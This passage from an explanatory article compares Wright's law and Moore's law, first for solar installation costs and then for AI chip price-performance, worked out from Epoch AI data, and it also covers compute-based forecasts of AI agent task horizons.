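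They did run a comparison of their own, on the costs of solar plants other than the panels, such as installation and permits. They fitted four models to five-year windows of data from different countries and forecast the later years:

- Wright's law with worldwide deployment
- Wright's law with each country's own deployment and one exponent for all countries
- Wright's law with each country's own deployment and its own exponent
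- Moore's law with one rate of decline for all countries

The version with a separate exponent for each country did visibly worse, probably because five years of data are too few to estimate so many exponents. The other three were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. The data covered 42 countries, but national costs moved together so closely that they were equivalent to only about five independent series. Baumgärtner and Farmer had expected Moore's law and the national version of Wright's law to perform alike, because deployment within countries had also grown exponentially.

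## What does the equivalence imply for forecasts of AI hardware and compute costs?

Sahal's identity also applies to the chips that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on these chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The cost of a given amount of computing power therefore fell by 33 percent a year, and m is ln 1.49, or 0.40. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so g is ln 2.5, or 0.92. Dividing m by g gives a Wright exponent of 0.44 and a learning rate of 26 percent.

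These exponents, and the scenarios below, are new calculations from Epoch AI's figures and not its own estimates. They change with the period chosen for g:

| Computing power measured | Growth per year | g | w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia chips, since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 0.83 | 0.48 | 28% |
| Quarterly sales, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 0.44 | 26% |
| Quarterly sales, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 1.19 | 0.33 | 21% |
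| Quarterly sales, 2023–2025 | 3.6-fold | 1.28 | 0.31 | 19% |

The 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold rates are also Epoch AI's. The 3.6-fold rate comes from multiplying the spending on each chip in Epoch AI's price data by the chip's performance per dollar, then fitting an exponential to the quarterly totals. It covers the same chips and the same twelve quarters as the 49 percent price trend, so the 19 percent learning rate is the most consistent estimate in the table. The price trend is also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90 percent interval running from 36 to 66 percent a year. With 2.5-fold sales growth, that range gives learning rates from 21 to 32 percent.

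All these exponents are below those for transistors (0.85) and DRAM (0.68). AI chips improved almost as fast as DRAM (m = 0.40 versus 0.45), but their sales grew much faster.

### The accounting trap

The computing power sold in a quarter equals the money spent multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. If spending grows at a logarithmic rate s, sales of computing power therefore grow at

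g = s + m

and Sahal's identity becomes

w = m/(m + s)

From 2023 to 2025, spending on AI chips grew about 2.4-fold a year, so s was 0.88. With m at 0.40, w is 0.40/(0.88 + 0.40), or 0.31, as in the table.

This exponent would be the same if chipmakers learned nothing from production. Suppose they raised price-performance by 49 percent a year on a fixed schedule, while AI companies expanded their budgets for unrelated reasons. An analyst would still find a learning rate of 19 percent. The apparent learning rate would have been 50 percent if budgets had stayed flat, and 10 percent if they had grown tenfold a year. This is the simplest form of Nordhaus's demand problem, with an elasticity of 1, because a 1 percent fall in price lets a given budget buy about 1 percent more computing power.

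### The surge of 2023

The AI boom offers a rough test of Wright's law because sales growth changed sharply. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price data rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $26.9 billion in the second quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's sales estimates, which begin in 2022, imply that the cumulative computing power sold grew about eightfold over those five quarters. At a learning rate of 26 percent, those three doublings should have raised price-performance about 2.5-fold, but it rose at only 6 percent a year.

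Progress then sped up. Price-performance rose 2.4-fold between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, as most spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cumulative computing power grew about 6.5-fold over the same months, which implies a learning rate of roughly 27 percent. A fit to the full period averages an early stretch of almost no improvement per doubling with a later stretch of rapid improvement.

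Moore's law also failed to predict the pause. At 49 percent a year, price-performance should have risen by about 65 percent over the five flat quarters. The error was smaller than that of Wright's law, but the episode is weak evidence for either law. New generations of chips take years to develop, so the sales of 2023 may have paid for improvements that had not yet reached the market. Epoch AI also assigns each chip a single price for its entire sales run, except for Nvidia's H100 and H200, whose assumed price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. For other chips, the data cannot show a price cut within a generation, so progress may look more sudden than it was.

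### Prices, margins and the choice of unit

The flat stretch may also hide falling costs, because Epoch AI uses sale prices for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and these prices include the seller's profit.

For Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centers, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners as the price of a chip. This makes their chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise average price-performance even if no chip became cheaper to make.

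Wright's law describes production cost, but an AI company forecasting its bills needs the price it will pay, which includes Nvidia's margin. The series also leaves out the cost of the rest of the server, and it uses peak performance from specification sheets, which can differ greatly from performance on real work.

The choice of unit matters even more. Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as powerful as its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, in constant dollars. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective, but anyone who measured cost per chip would conclude that costs had risen with experience. Over nine years, the gain in cost-effectiveness again averages about 49 percent a year, so the pace of 2023 to 2025 was not unusual.

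The sales and price series also measure computing power differently. Epoch AI states sales in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. The price series instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s on the sales measure, but nearly four on the price measure if it costs the $43,000 that Epoch AI lists. Counting only 8-bit operations would lower the growth of price-performance to roughly 40 percent a year. This is another reason why it is safer to take m and g from the same dataset.

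Changing the unit changes both rates at once. If a new measure makes each year's chips look better by an extra logarithmic rate u, it adds u to the growth of price-performance and to the growth of output:

w = (m + u)/(g + u)

For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. These figures give a u of ln(4.6/2.6), or 0.57. Combining this with the earlier price trend raises the exponent from 0.42 to 0.64 and the learning rate from 25 to 36 percent for the same chips.

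### If sales growth slows

If the amount of computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while price-performance grows 49 percent a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year. Capital expenditure on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If all of it grew at that rate, it would reach about $13 trillion a year after five years.

Suppose instead that the computing power sold each year grows only 1.5-fold a year for five years. Under Moore's law, price-performance still rises by a factor of

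1.49^5 = 7.3

Wright's law requires cumulative production. Let sales in the latest year be 1. If they had been growing 2.5-fold a year, sales in earlier years were 0.4, 0.16 and so on, and the total so far is

1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67

The next five years add

1.5 + 2.25 + 3.38 + 5.06 + 7.59 = 19.78

The total rises to 21.45, which is 12.9 times its starting value. With w = 0.435, price-performance rises by a factor of

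12.9^0.435 = 3.0

For a mixed model, let half of past progress be exogenous, close to the split in the wartime study. Then h is 0.199, b is 0.218, and the gain is

exp(5 × 0.199) × 12.9^0.218 = 2.71 × 1.74 = 4.7

| Years after slowdown | Yearly sales | Cumulative computing power | Moore's law | Even mix | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
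| 3 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The last three columns show price-performance relative to year 0. The two laws' forecasts diverge gradually because cumulative production keeps growing faster than yearly sales for a while. Cumulative production grows 1.9-fold in the first year of the slowdown and still slightly more than 1.5-fold in the fifth.

The budgets differ as much as the prices. In year 5, buyers want 7.6 times as much computing power as in year 0. Their yearly spending would be about the same as before under Moore's law, 1.6 times as much under the even mix, and 2.5 times as much under Wright's law. The gap would be wider with the exponent of 0.31 from the matched data, which gives only a 2.2-fold gain in price-performance on the same path of cumulative production.

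This scenario fixes the amount of computing power sold. If we fix the growth of spending instead, Wright's law makes a slowdown feed on itself, because slower spending growth means less experience, which means slower price declines and still less computing power. Once growth has settled down, m = w·g, so g = s + w·g and

g = s/(1 − w)

Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of spending halves, from 0.52 to 0.26. Under Wright's law, the growth rate of computing power also halves, from 0.92 to 0.46, or from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold a year. Under Moore's law, it falls only to 0.66, or 1.9-fold a year, because chips keep improving at their old pace.

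### Forecasting AI capabilities from time or from compute

Forecasts of AI capabilities involve a similar choice. The evaluation organization METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of the software tasks they can complete with 50 percent reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The simplest forecast extrapolates this trend as a function of time, as Moore's law does for cost.

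*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend but allows its pace to change. Limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow the trend. AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it, and longer tasks might also become easier to master as agents improve. Older forecasts also depended on compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and put the median date for human-level AI at 2050. Tom Davidson's later model added the automation of software and hardware research and predicted 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and updating the model's inputs moved its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

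Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie task length to compute with the same kind of ratio as Sahal's identity:

future growth in task length = (past growth in task length / past growth in compute) × future growth in compute

The ratio comes from OpenAI, whose compute for research and development and whose models' task lengths both grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025.

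Their argument has two parts. First, task length depends on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Second, companies improve those algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for experimental compute,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures the returns to more experiments. Once growth is steady, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total compute, and task length is a power of effective compute, then halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length.

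The second part of the argument is close to Wright's law. Multiplying the equation by A^(β−1) shows that A^β increases at a rate proportional to E^λ, so A^β, apart from its starting value, is proportional to the running total of E^λ. When λ is 1, algorithmic efficiency is a power of cumulative experimental compute, with exponent 1/β.

The ratio alone, like an experience curve, cannot show what causes the progress, so Whitfill and his coauthors also looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which the algorithms stay nearly the same while training compute varies. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, task length rose roughly as a power of compute, with an estimated exponent of 0.454, so doubling training compute increases task length by about 37 percent. This supports the link between training compute and task length, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic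 progress. Whitfill and his coauthors don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models.

One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. If the flattening among the largest models is real, both delays would be longer.

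To convert OpenAI's spending into computing power, Whitfill and colleagues nevertheless rely on Moore's law, assuming that performance per dollar keeps improving at its yearly rate from 2018 to 2025. If chips follow Wright's law and the rest of the industry also slows, each dollar will buy less computing power than they assume. Under their proportional rule, halving spending growth, as in the earlier example, would cut the growth of task length by 28 percent if hardware follows Moore's law and by 50 percent if it follows Wright's law.

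The model could also be too pessimistic. It treats compute as the only bottleneck in research, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress by supplying research labour. Accounting for human researchers changes the forecast little. If compute growth halves while staffing keeps growing, the growth of task length falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI systems doing research could change the forecast much more if their numbers and abilities grew quickly.

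Forecasting from calendar time can also be defended, because some steps in research take months whatever the budget, and the forces that speed progress up may roughly cancel those that slow it down. But if progress would stop without investment, a large enough cut in investment should at least slow it. Forecasters cannot tell how large that cut must be from a trend fitted to years when investment grew rapidly.

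Data from 2026 do not settle the matter, because the slowdown that OpenAI projects has not begun. In November, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Growth in worldwide chip sales has fallen from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, which halves the logarithmic growth rate. But those chips also serve users, and Whitfill's model covers only the compute that a developer spends on research and training.
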